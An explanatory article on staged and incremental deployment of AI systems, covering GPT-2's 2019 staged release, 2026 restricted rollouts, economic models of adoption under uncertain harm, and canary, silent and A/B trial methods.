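# Staged and incremental deployment of high-impact AI systems

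## What staged deployment is and where the practice came from

Staged deployment is the practice of putting an AI system into use in steps, each reaching further than the last. During each stage, the developer holds some limit fixed, for example on who may use the system or what it may do. At the end of the stage, the developer decides whether to widen the system's use, hold it where it is, or withdraw it. Engineers call withdrawing a released system, or returning its users to the previous version, a rollback. The last stage is usually general availability, when anyone who accepts the terms can use the system. OpenAI began a "limited preview" of its GPT-5.6 models with a small group of partners in June 2026 and planned general availability within weeks, according to Mint's *OpenAI limits rollout of advanced models. Blame the Feds* (2026).

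Iterative deployment, which is often confused with staged deployment, means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using experience with each to prepare the next. OpenAI adopted it as a principle, and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the reason: the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In staged deployment, the system is already finished and the developer decides how widely to release it. A company can practise either without the other. For example, it might release every new model to everybody on the first day and still learn from each one for its successor.

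Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable of their time. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that British and American regulatory discussions often use this term where European law uses "general-purpose AI models". Such a model can translate, write software and hold a conversation, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

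### What a stage can limit

For models that run on a company's own servers, as the forum post *Staged release* observes, the term has no precise definition. In practice developers have restricted quite different things:

- The number of users. The strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, went first to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).
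- The kind of user. OpenAI kept one model built for long-running tasks to limited internal use, and paused even that when new kinds of failure appeared, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
- The size of the model. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019, smallest first.
- Functions. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, released Fable 5 as a version of its Mythos model that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* (2026).
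- Places. After a government order had led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 offline, the company could restore it first to some "trusted" organisations in the United States, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Robotaxi companies open one city at a time.
- Autonomy. Self-driving cars usually carry a human safety driver before they carry passengers alone.
- Access to the model itself, which can run through the company's servers or extend to the model's weights.

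Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, block an account or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer roll back the release, because the copies keep working. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to release them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server first and meant to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

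### Three purposes

A developer may release a system in stages to learn about it, to limit how many people an error reaches, or to give others time to prepare. Learning requires early users who do roughly what later users will do with the system, and someone to record the results. Limiting the reach of an error requires only a cap on the number of users, which works even if nobody is monitoring the system. Preparation requires that outsiders know what is coming and can do something useful about it in the time available.

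A release may therefore serve one purpose and not another. A company that quietly tries a model on fifty of its employees learns something and exposes few people, but nobody outside can prepare for a product they have not heard of. If the company instead announces a powerful model and withholds it, outsiders are warned, but the developer gains no experience of public use. With the small GPT-2 models, OpenAI limited how capable each copy was but not how many people a fault might reach, since anyone could download them.

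### Drug trials and gradual software releases

Medicine has introduced new drugs in stages for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration wrote three phases of human testing into its rules in 1963, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In phase 1, researchers generally give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to at most several hundred patients to see whether it works against the disease and what its common short-term side effects are. In phase 3, they test it on several hundred to several thousand people to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks, usually by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. In phase 4, after approval, they monitor thousands of ordinary patients for harms too rare or too slow to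 have shown up before.

Software companies came to gradual release in a different way. The older form is the beta test, in which a limited group uses a product before its full release so that the maker can learn how it behaves. Google ran a famously long beta test of its mail service Gmail, which it opened by invitation in 2004, opened to everyone in 2007 and labelled "beta" until 2009. As programs moved onto companies' own servers, engineers gained finer control through the canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Engineers send a small share of users to the new version, compare its crashes and errors with those of the old one, and then either raise the share or return everyone to the old version. Apple offers app developers a fixed seven-day schedule for automatic updates, which reach 1% of users on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally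 all of them. Developers can pause the release at any stage.

The steps in drug trials and canary releases serve different purposes. Each phase of a drug trial is designed to answer a different question, and the drug's maker has to convince a regulator before the drug goes on sale. In a canary release, the company repeatedly checks whether the new version fails more often than the old one as it reaches more users, and judges the results itself, often within hours. Computer security is a closer model for giving outsiders time to respond, which is not the main purpose of either tradition. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software's maker before they tell the public. OpenAI had this custom in mind in 2019 when it called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

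### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company had trained the model only to predict the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more, often coherently, though it took a few tries to get a good sample and the model sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. It therefore withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code, and released a smaller version with 124 million parameters, which it first reported as 117 million.

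The announcement promised only a further public discussion in six months, with no plan to release successively larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. The company knew that others could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, when it released the second model, which had 355 million parameters. It judged this model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one, and thought that many others could already train something similar. It also released a large collection of text produced by all four sizes of model, so that outsiders could study bias and detection without access to the two largest, which it began sharing privately with partners in AI and security. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies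 and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

By August, when the 774-million-parameter model came out, four research institutions were studying the two largest versions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether its output could still be detected after the model was trained further on specialised text. In one group of readers in the Cornell study, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure partly reflects human selection.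 OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, and that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to release the largest version.

Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November. One reason it gave was that readers at Cornell, scoring the text for credibility out of ten, had given the full model 6.91, hardly more than the 6.72 of the model already in circulation. The 355-million-parameter model had scored 6.07. OpenAI therefore had a decision rule, which many staged releases have lacked. But the rule compares each model only with the one before, so a series of small increases could each pass even if they added up to a large one. Credibility is also not all that matters to a propagandist. The Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, including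 white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use on its own. To see why, suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 articles, it will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so people will have written about five in six of the articles it flags. In August, OpenAI had said that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

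OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months. This offers only limited reassurance, because the released models ran on other people's machines, where the company could not see their output. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### How critics replied

The argument had started within days of the announcement. The post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the site of the research group fast.ai, took no final position but set out a case for release because that side had received little careful thought. Hugh Zhang (2019) argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop, he argued, did little damage to society because everyone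 learned that photographs can be faked. In his view, withholding GPT-2 would slow the public's learning about this new kind of deception and damage the habit of open publication on which AI research had grown. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies, but asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news and could flag GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers objected that withholding a strong generator hampers defenders, because such a generator is the best available tool for detecting generated text. Withholding it would also hardly stop a serious adversary, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train. The team still did not publish that model's weights openly, but gave them to more than 30 research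 teams that applied. Zellers called the vetting slow and its rules one-sided.

OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered the comparison with Photoshop by pointing out that fake media had never been so easy to generate, nor people so reliant on social media for the truth. The two camps disagreed mainly about whether delay helps those who must prepare. It does if a warning is enough for them to get ready, but if they need the model itself, delay loses them time unless the developer shares it with them privately, as OpenAI began to do in May.

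The delay kept the full GPT-2 model's capabilities out of general circulation for roughly six months. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2* (2019), published the weights of a full-size model with results similar to the original's on most tests. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done much of the work, using about $50,000 of computing. Withholding the original after that protected very little. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release. People were still disputing whether OpenAI had been too cautious in 2025, when Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history (Fortune,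 2025).

### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later placed that model's release in a broader framework. Her 2023 paper arranges generative AI releases along a gradient of six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system as time passes | GPT-2 |
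| Hosted | Simple use through a web page or chat window | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries sent by other programs, sometimes further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

More open releases let outside researchers examine a system more thoroughly and leave power less concentrated in a few companies, but they give the developer less control over misuse. At most levels of openness, the developer can separately choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people.

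Solaiman places GPT-2 at the second most closed level, based on how it was originally released, and notes that it might count as downloadable today. The placement is a little awkward because the other five levels describe how much access people have at a given moment, whereas staged release describes a change over time. In the summer of 2019, anyone could download the smaller GPT-2 models, but only a few partners had access to the largest. Solaiman also describes the stages as taking place over a predetermined period, which leaves open whether developers can change the plan based on what they learn. There is no standard for how long the stages should last, though serious research on social effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

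Solaiman surveyed model releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that restricted access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly remained relatively open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution may explain part of this, but the companies that could afford to train such models also had commercial reasons to keep them closed.

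## Why uncertainty about harm can favour starting small

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether the model would do serious damage. Economists argue for caution in such decisions when harm is possible but uncertain, some information about it will arrive later, and some choices may be impossible to reverse by then (irreversibility). Anyone who has held back can still act on the new information, but going ahead may remove that choice. The value of keeping it open is called option value.

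An example shows how much each part matters. Suppose a system at full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a one-in-five chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period of use, for a net loss of 3. On average, full use gains 0.2 per period. Payoffs in the second period are multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9, because people generally prefer benefits sooner.

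| What happens after the first period | Release to everyone now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| The truth emerges, but the release is irreversible | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| The truth emerges, and the release is reversible | 0.92 | 0.72 |

In the middle row, waiting is better even though immediate release has a positive expected payoff. Someone who waits has a four-in-five chance of a safe system worth 0.9 and otherwise loses nothing. The result does not depend on risk aversion, but it does require both information and irreversibility, since waiting is worse in the other two rows.

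A small start is not the best option in any row, however. Costs and benefits here are proportional to the number of users, so releasing to half of them gives a result midway between the two columns. A partial release can be best only if this proportionality fails. In economic models of AI adoption, it fails because sectors of the economy differ, because use itself produces information, or because each additional trial user reveals less than the one before.

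### When risk becomes clearer with time

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some sectors cannot switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

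In this model, society learns by waiting, and it learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come. If μ is this probability, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it were coming, then μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) per year. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4%, and after 40 to 3.3%.

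A planner acting for the whole of society should switch a sector to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with it. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

new − old > μ × λ × η × [old/(ρ − g) + (D − 1) × new/(ρ − h)]

"New" and "old" are the sector's yearly output with each technology, so the left side is the gain from switching. On the right, μ × λ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector cannot then switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck after the disaster, which is the old technology's output plus damage equal to D times the new output, minus the new output. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies improve at yearly rates g and h. Dividing by ρ − g or ρ − h turns a growing yearly amount into a single present value.

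Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, g at 2% and η at one half, and in their slower case h is 2.6%. In a sector where the damage would be three times its output, the new technology would produce about 13% more than the old one after 20 years without harm, but the expected loss from getting stuck with it is about 44% of the old output, so the sector should wait. After 40 years the gain is 27% and the expected loss is 19%, so the sector should already have switched.

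Each sector switches only once. Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, and those that would suffer least adopt first. Adoption is also typically convex: it starts slowly and then speeds up. The expected cost is proportional to μ, so each time μ halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice as much net damage, and later falls in μ therefore allow more sectors to adopt than earlier ones. If sectors instead differ only in how well the technology suits them, learning tends to make adoption start quickly and then slow down.

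With damage ranging from one to five times output across the sectors, the model gives these results for a technology improving by 2.6% a year and for one improving by 3.8%:

| Years without a disaster | Probability of disaster | Sectors using the 2.6% technology | Sectors using the 3.8% technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
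| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | all | all |

The faster technology comes into use earlier, in year 9 instead of year 18, because it soon offers a larger gain. But it reaches full use later, in year 59 instead of year 43. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this delay. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible damage also grows faster. Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, benefits far in the future count almost as much as benefits today, so a short delay reduces the total only slightly.

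The size of this effect depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. A permanent yearly loss counts as about 71 times its first year's value if growth is 2.6%, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. The calculation also assumes that this growth continues forever. For sectors whose damage would be smaller than their output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their parameter values, so the dates in the table are best read as illustrative.

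The model supports slow adoption but only partly supports staged deployment. In the model, a sector adopts early because it gains from the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that nobody else learns from its experience. They defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also note that early use might speed up learning and so justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that question to future work.

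### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that a planner learns about harm only if people use the system, and learns faster if more of them do. His model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses a scale of use x, from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). The benefit at full scale is b, the damage if the system is harmful is d, the probability that it is harmful is μ, and the discount factor is δ. If the system is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals x, so use at half scale reveals the harm half the time. As in the opening example, b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9.

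Without any learning, the planner should use the system at full scale whenever the average benefit exceeds the average damage, which is the case up to a harm probability of b/d, or 0.25. Learning changes this. If the planner can withdraw the system after the first period, the expected payoff is:

x(b − μd) + δ × max[0, b − μd + μx(d − b)]

The first term is the average result of the first period. The second is the value of deciding again with whatever the first period has revealed. With probability μx, the planner discovers the harm and avoids a net loss of d − b. The second term cannot fall below zero because the planner can always choose not to use the system.

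The best first step is either full use or no use. Suppose that the probability of harm is 0.3, which would rule out release if nobody could learn from it. Full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period but settles whether the system is safe. The 70% chance that it is safe is then worth 0.63, for a total of 0.43. Use at half scale gains only 0.125, and use at one-tenth scale loses 0.02. The one-tenth trial has no benefit because it cannot change the decision. Even if it reveals no harm, the probability of harm falls only from 30% to 27.8%, which is still above the break-even point of 25%, so the planner would withdraw the system anyway.

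Full use is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 0.39. A planner who can reverse the release and learns only from use should therefore accept systems that would seem too dangerous if the planner could learn nothing from using them.

If the release is irreversible, the planner can still expand use after the first period but cannot reduce it. As long as a quiet first period would lead to full use in the second, the expected payoff becomes:

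(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The part that creates a reason for stages is x(1 − x). A larger first step makes it more likely that the planner will discover the harm, but it leaves fewer people whom the discovery can protect. The product of the two is greatest at half scale. The rest of the expression pulls the best first step above one half when the system is worth using on average, and below one half when it is not. Setting the slope to zero gives:

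x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

At a harm probability of 0.2, this comes to about 68.5% of full scale.

| Probability of harm | Best first step if nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and release is reversible | If use reveals harm and release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | full | full | full |
| 0.20 | full | full | 68.5% |
| 0.27 | none | full | 45% |
| 0.35 | none | full | none |
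| 0.40 | none | none | none |

The formulas printed in the January 2024 draft differ from these and do not follow from the draft's own payoffs. They would put the threshold in the reversible case at 0.61 and the irreversible first step at 94%. Correcting them does not change the qualitative conclusions. When release is irreversible, the possibility of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder, as the rows for 0.20 and 0.27 show. In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Gans still concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly when adoption is reversible.

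Gans's model does not justify very small first steps, at least with these numbers. In the irreversible case, the best first step falls gradually from full scale to about 41% as the probability of harm rises from 0.149 to 0.286, then drops straight to zero. At a probability of 0.2, the best first step is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for releasing to everyone at once and 0.25 for starting at 10%.

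This is partly because the planner has only one chance to revise the decision. In a model with many steps, the planner can start lower and build up. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* shows that gradual investment is optimal under some conditions on how quickly learning speeds up as investment grows. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study many separate adopters whose choices are irreversible and whose experience gradually becomes public. Adopting now speeds up learning for everyone, while waiting preserves option value. Adopters who decide for themselves ignore the value of the information they generate for others, so each has a reason to let others go first.

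The best first step therefore depends heavily on how much can be learned without release, through what Gans calls "lab learning". Suppose again that the probability of harm is 0.2 and the release is irreversible. If research had more than about a 37% chance of revealing the harm during the first period, whether or not anyone used the system, the best first step would be zero, compared with 68.5% when learning comes only from use.

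Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans argues that lab learning works best when a system behaves in the laboratory much as it will in the world, and he gives medicines and building codes as examples of regulators screening in advance. Lab learning is less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A teacher can see at once that a chatbot makes homework harder to assess, but not whether, over several years, pupils will lose motivation or find better ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument for general readers, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

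Some harms become visible only after people have used a technology widely and for long enough. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for such a side effect in a model that combines learning from use with learning over time. Expanding quickly might miss the harm, and so might waiting at a small scale. New information can also change the meaning of earlier results, so a planner cannot simply add what is learned from use to what is learned over time.

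The argument for learning from use also depends on somebody being able to respond once the harm appears. It does not apply to harm from which nobody could recover. Economic Policy's summary accordingly presents the dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman as one about non-existential risks, which do not threaten humanity's survival.

### When the first users reveal the most

A small trial can be best, even for a reversible release, if the first users provide more information than later ones. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes this in its model of beta testing. A trial gives useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of trial users and κ is the number at which information becomes certain. Because α is below 1, each additional user raises this probability by less than the one before. With α = 0.5, a trial with 1% of the users needed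 for certainty has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 25% of them has a 50% chance. In Gans's model, the chance rises in proportion to the number of users.

If the expected benefits of a system exceed the expected harms, the planner in this model releases it to everyone straight away. Otherwise the planner runs a trial, accepting an expected loss on each trial user in return for a better decision about the whole population later. The best trial size is:

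m = κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here N is the population. Λ is the expected gain per person from being able to make an informed decision later, divided by the expected loss per trial user now, after allowing for the value of time.

Suppose α is 0.5, information becomes certain with 1 million users, and the population is 100 million. If Λ is 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the best trial has 250,000 users. If Λ is 0.015, the best trial has 562,500 users. If Λ is 0.02 or more, the best trial has 1 million users, because more users would reveal nothing further.

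In the formula, the expected loss grows with the number of trial users, while the expected value of the information grows more and more slowly. Suppose the expected loss per trial user is one unit. With Λ at 0.01, information that can guide a decision for 100 million people is worth 1 million units. A trial of 10,000 people has a 10% chance of producing that information, for a net gain of 90,000 units. With 250,000 people, the chance is 50% and the net gain is 250,000 units. With a million people, the trial is certain to produce the information, but the expected loss equals the information's value, so the net gain is zero.

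In this model, developers choose larger trials than society would, for two reasons. First, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer and the user, which economists call an externality. A developer who bears little of that harm counts less harm from each trial user and expects a larger gain from a later release. Second, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the risks. If the developer's Λ were 0.015 while society's was 0.01, the developer would enrol 562,500 people, and society's net gain would fall from 250,000 units to 187,500.

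The gap is much wider over whether to hold a trial at all. If the developer shares society's beliefs but suffers from the externality only as much as one household does, it will skip the trial and release to everyone unless the expected harm is about 100 million times the level at which society would want a trial, because it ignores the harm to all other households. Liability and loss of reputation would narrow this gap, but the unregulated version of the model includes neither. Guerreiro and colleagues argue for mandatory testing. They also note that people used to find it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about social risks, and they cite Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that companies do.

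This model favours trials partly because it assumes that the first users reveal a lot relative to their number. Under that assumption, whenever immediate release is not worthwhile, some trial is, however small the chance that the system will prove safe. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that if trials had a fixed cost, some systems would be worth neither releasing nor testing. The assumption about early users is also more plausible for a common fault, which a few thousand people may well encounter, than for a rare one.

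The model also depends on the developer being able to undo the trial. In Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis, information about the future has no value if the developer cannot reverse a release at all, so there is no reason to run a trial. Gans's irreversible case is milder, because existing users must keep the system but the planner can still protect everyone else. Real releases can resemble either case. GPT-2 was closer to Gans's, because OpenAI could not recall the small models people had downloaded but could still withhold the largest one. If a single leaked copy is enough to let anyone use a system, the release is closer to Guerreiro and colleagues' case, because the planner can no longer protect anyone.

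### What delay costs

Any limit on use also keeps a system from people it would have helped. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a trade-off between learning by using a technology, which risks irreversibly spreading a dangerous one, and learning by waiting, which delays the benefits of a good one.

Starting small can lead to deaths that a full release would have prevented. Suppose that a medical system in Gans's irreversible case would, at full use, prevent 1,000 deaths in each period if it is safe and cause 3,000 more deaths than it prevents if it is harmful. The probability of harm is 0.2, so the best first step is 68.5% of full scale. If the system is safe, about 315 people die in the first period whom a full release would have saved. Averaged over the safe and harmful cases, the staged release saves 63 fewer lives than a full release in the first period. It saves 116 more in the second, after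 discounting, because the planner may discover the harm before exposing everyone. Over both periods, the staged release therefore saves 53 more lives on average.

A first step of 10% would look more careful than one of 68.5%, but it would lead to 131 more deaths on average than an immediate full release, with 180 more in the first period and only 49 fewer in the second. These figures are invented, but they show that both caution and speed can lead to deaths. Deaths caused by delay are also harder to notice, because an incident report can record a patient harmed by a system but not one who died before it became available.

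Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies very long delays in benefits. In year 30, the faster technology would produce 72% more than the old one, yet 86% of sectors should still not be using it. Part of the reason is that a short delay only slightly reduces the very large total of future benefits. That may be a reasonable way to add up economic output over generations, but it doesn't help someone who would have lived if the technology had come sooner. The model also leaves out ways of preventing misuse directly, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or other measures could prevent it.

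Delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime. According to Economic Policy's summary, pausing AI is justified only if people learn about its harms during the pause. Delay can also be useful without any learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop safeguards or institutions. This change happens no faster, and possibly more slowly, at larger scale. Holding back then allows time for both mitigation and learning, and they use this version of the model to support a changing limit on how fast a technology may spread.

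*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies the idea of preparation to computer security. It models a developer who can release an AI system first to those who defend software. The value of this head start depends on how quickly they repair vulnerabilities, and the model also includes the cost of delay. Nobody can observe that cost directly, and it varies between companies and releases, so the paper tries a range of values to find where the decision is not obvious. Such a model can show how large the cost must be to change the decision, but not how large it is for a particular system.

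A company deciding whether to adopt AI has a further reason to wait, since a better system may soon be available. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms in this position. Greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting, but it can also raise the value of a pilot, provided the firm learns something it can apply to later systems. A demonstration that leaves no lasting skill or knowledge has little value of this kind. Faster expected progress can also delay full deployment when a system installed today would benefit little from later improvements. The firm may then do best to begin a pilot at once and keep learning while it postpones the larger commitment.

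The 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, illustrates how hard it is to judge a delay afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, thought the call seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing. But the absence of harm is only weak evidence about how large the risk was. If the chance of serious harm over those years had been one in five, there would still have been a four in five chance of seeing none.

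## How a limited trial detects errors

Economic models of staged release assume some probability that a trial will reveal harm. In a real trial, that probability depends on how often the harm occurs, how many people use the system, and whether anyone notices and records it. The developer must also distinguish harm caused by the new system from harm that would have happened anyway.

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a typical trial at the ride-hailing company Uber. The team first chooses who could receive a change to the app, for example everyone in the United States with a certain version on an Android phone. It then chooses what to measure, such as the share of sessions with a crash, and how large a deterioration it wants to detect. Software picks users at random for the new version, along with an equally large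 comparison group that keeps the old one. While the stage runs, a statistical test repeatedly compares the two groups and alerts the team if the new version performs worse. As in any canary release, the team then either withdraws the change or moves it to the next stage. A rollout might take five days:

| Day | Users with the new version | Comparison group with the old version | Other users with the old version |
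|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5 | 100% | none | none |

A team should set its measures and rules before the trial because it could otherwise choose them to suit the results. If it watches twenty unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. A team that wants to go ahead can just as easily find a measure that improved by chance.

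A trial with very few users will rarely raise an alarm, so the absence of one is not enough to justify widening the release. Zhao and colleagues complete a release only when the trial has had a good chance of detecting the smallest deterioration the team cares about. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian of Netflix instead pass a new version when they can be confident that any difference from the old one is smaller than a tolerance they fixed in advance.

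Uber keeps the two measured groups the same size to avoid an error called Simpson's paradox. Suppose the old and new versions both crash in 1% of sessions on Monday and 2% on Thursday. If 1% of users have the new version on Monday and 50% on Thursday, and everyone else serves as the comparison group, nearly all of the new version's sessions come from Thursday. Over the two days, its crash rate is 1.98%, against 1.34% for the old version, so it appears to crash almost 50% more often even though the two versions are equally reliable.

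### Silent trials

A developer can begin with a silent trial, or shadow mode, in which the new system processes real cases as they arrive but nobody acts on its answers. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with what happened to the patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial of chest X-ray software, in which British radiologists could not see the software's output. The hospitals used the results to adjust the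 software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

Silent trials, which hide the system's output from doctors, can reveal wrong answers, incompatible data and technical breakdowns under ordinary working conditions. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that these trials cannot directly show whether the system saves time or changes clinical decisions. Doctors who see the output might ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one, and a silent trial cannot detect either mistake.

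Good results in one place may not carry over to another. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warns that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in the next. It presents *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found no formal guidelines for running silent trials in healthcare.

### Live comparisons

To learn how people respond to a system, the developer has to let some of them use it. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one. This makes the two groups alike on average, so the new version probably caused any difference between them that is too large to be random variation.

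Netflix runs its canary releases as A/B tests. In one, a fault prevented several kinds of device from playing films, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, the new version lengthened the wait before a film started, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues compare all the waiting times in each group, not just the averages, because a new version could make the longest waits longer without changing the average. The tests can detect faults this quickly only because many people press play every second and the faults show immediately. They could not do the same for a harm that takes months to develop.

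The comparison ends when everyone has the new version, so some companies keep a small group, called a holdout group, on the old one. The effect of a new design, good or bad, often fades as users get used to it. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how the professional network LinkedIn holds back about 5% of users, usually for more than a month, to find out whether an early effect lasts. But Xu and colleagues also found that most teams eventually ended their holdouts without learning anything, and recommend using one only to answer a clear question.

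Random assignment of individuals works less well in a hospital, where the same doctor may treat patients with and without the new software and apply what it has taught her to both. Researchers can instead introduce the system site by site in random order, as in this example:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | old | new | new | new |
| Hospital B | old | old | new | new |
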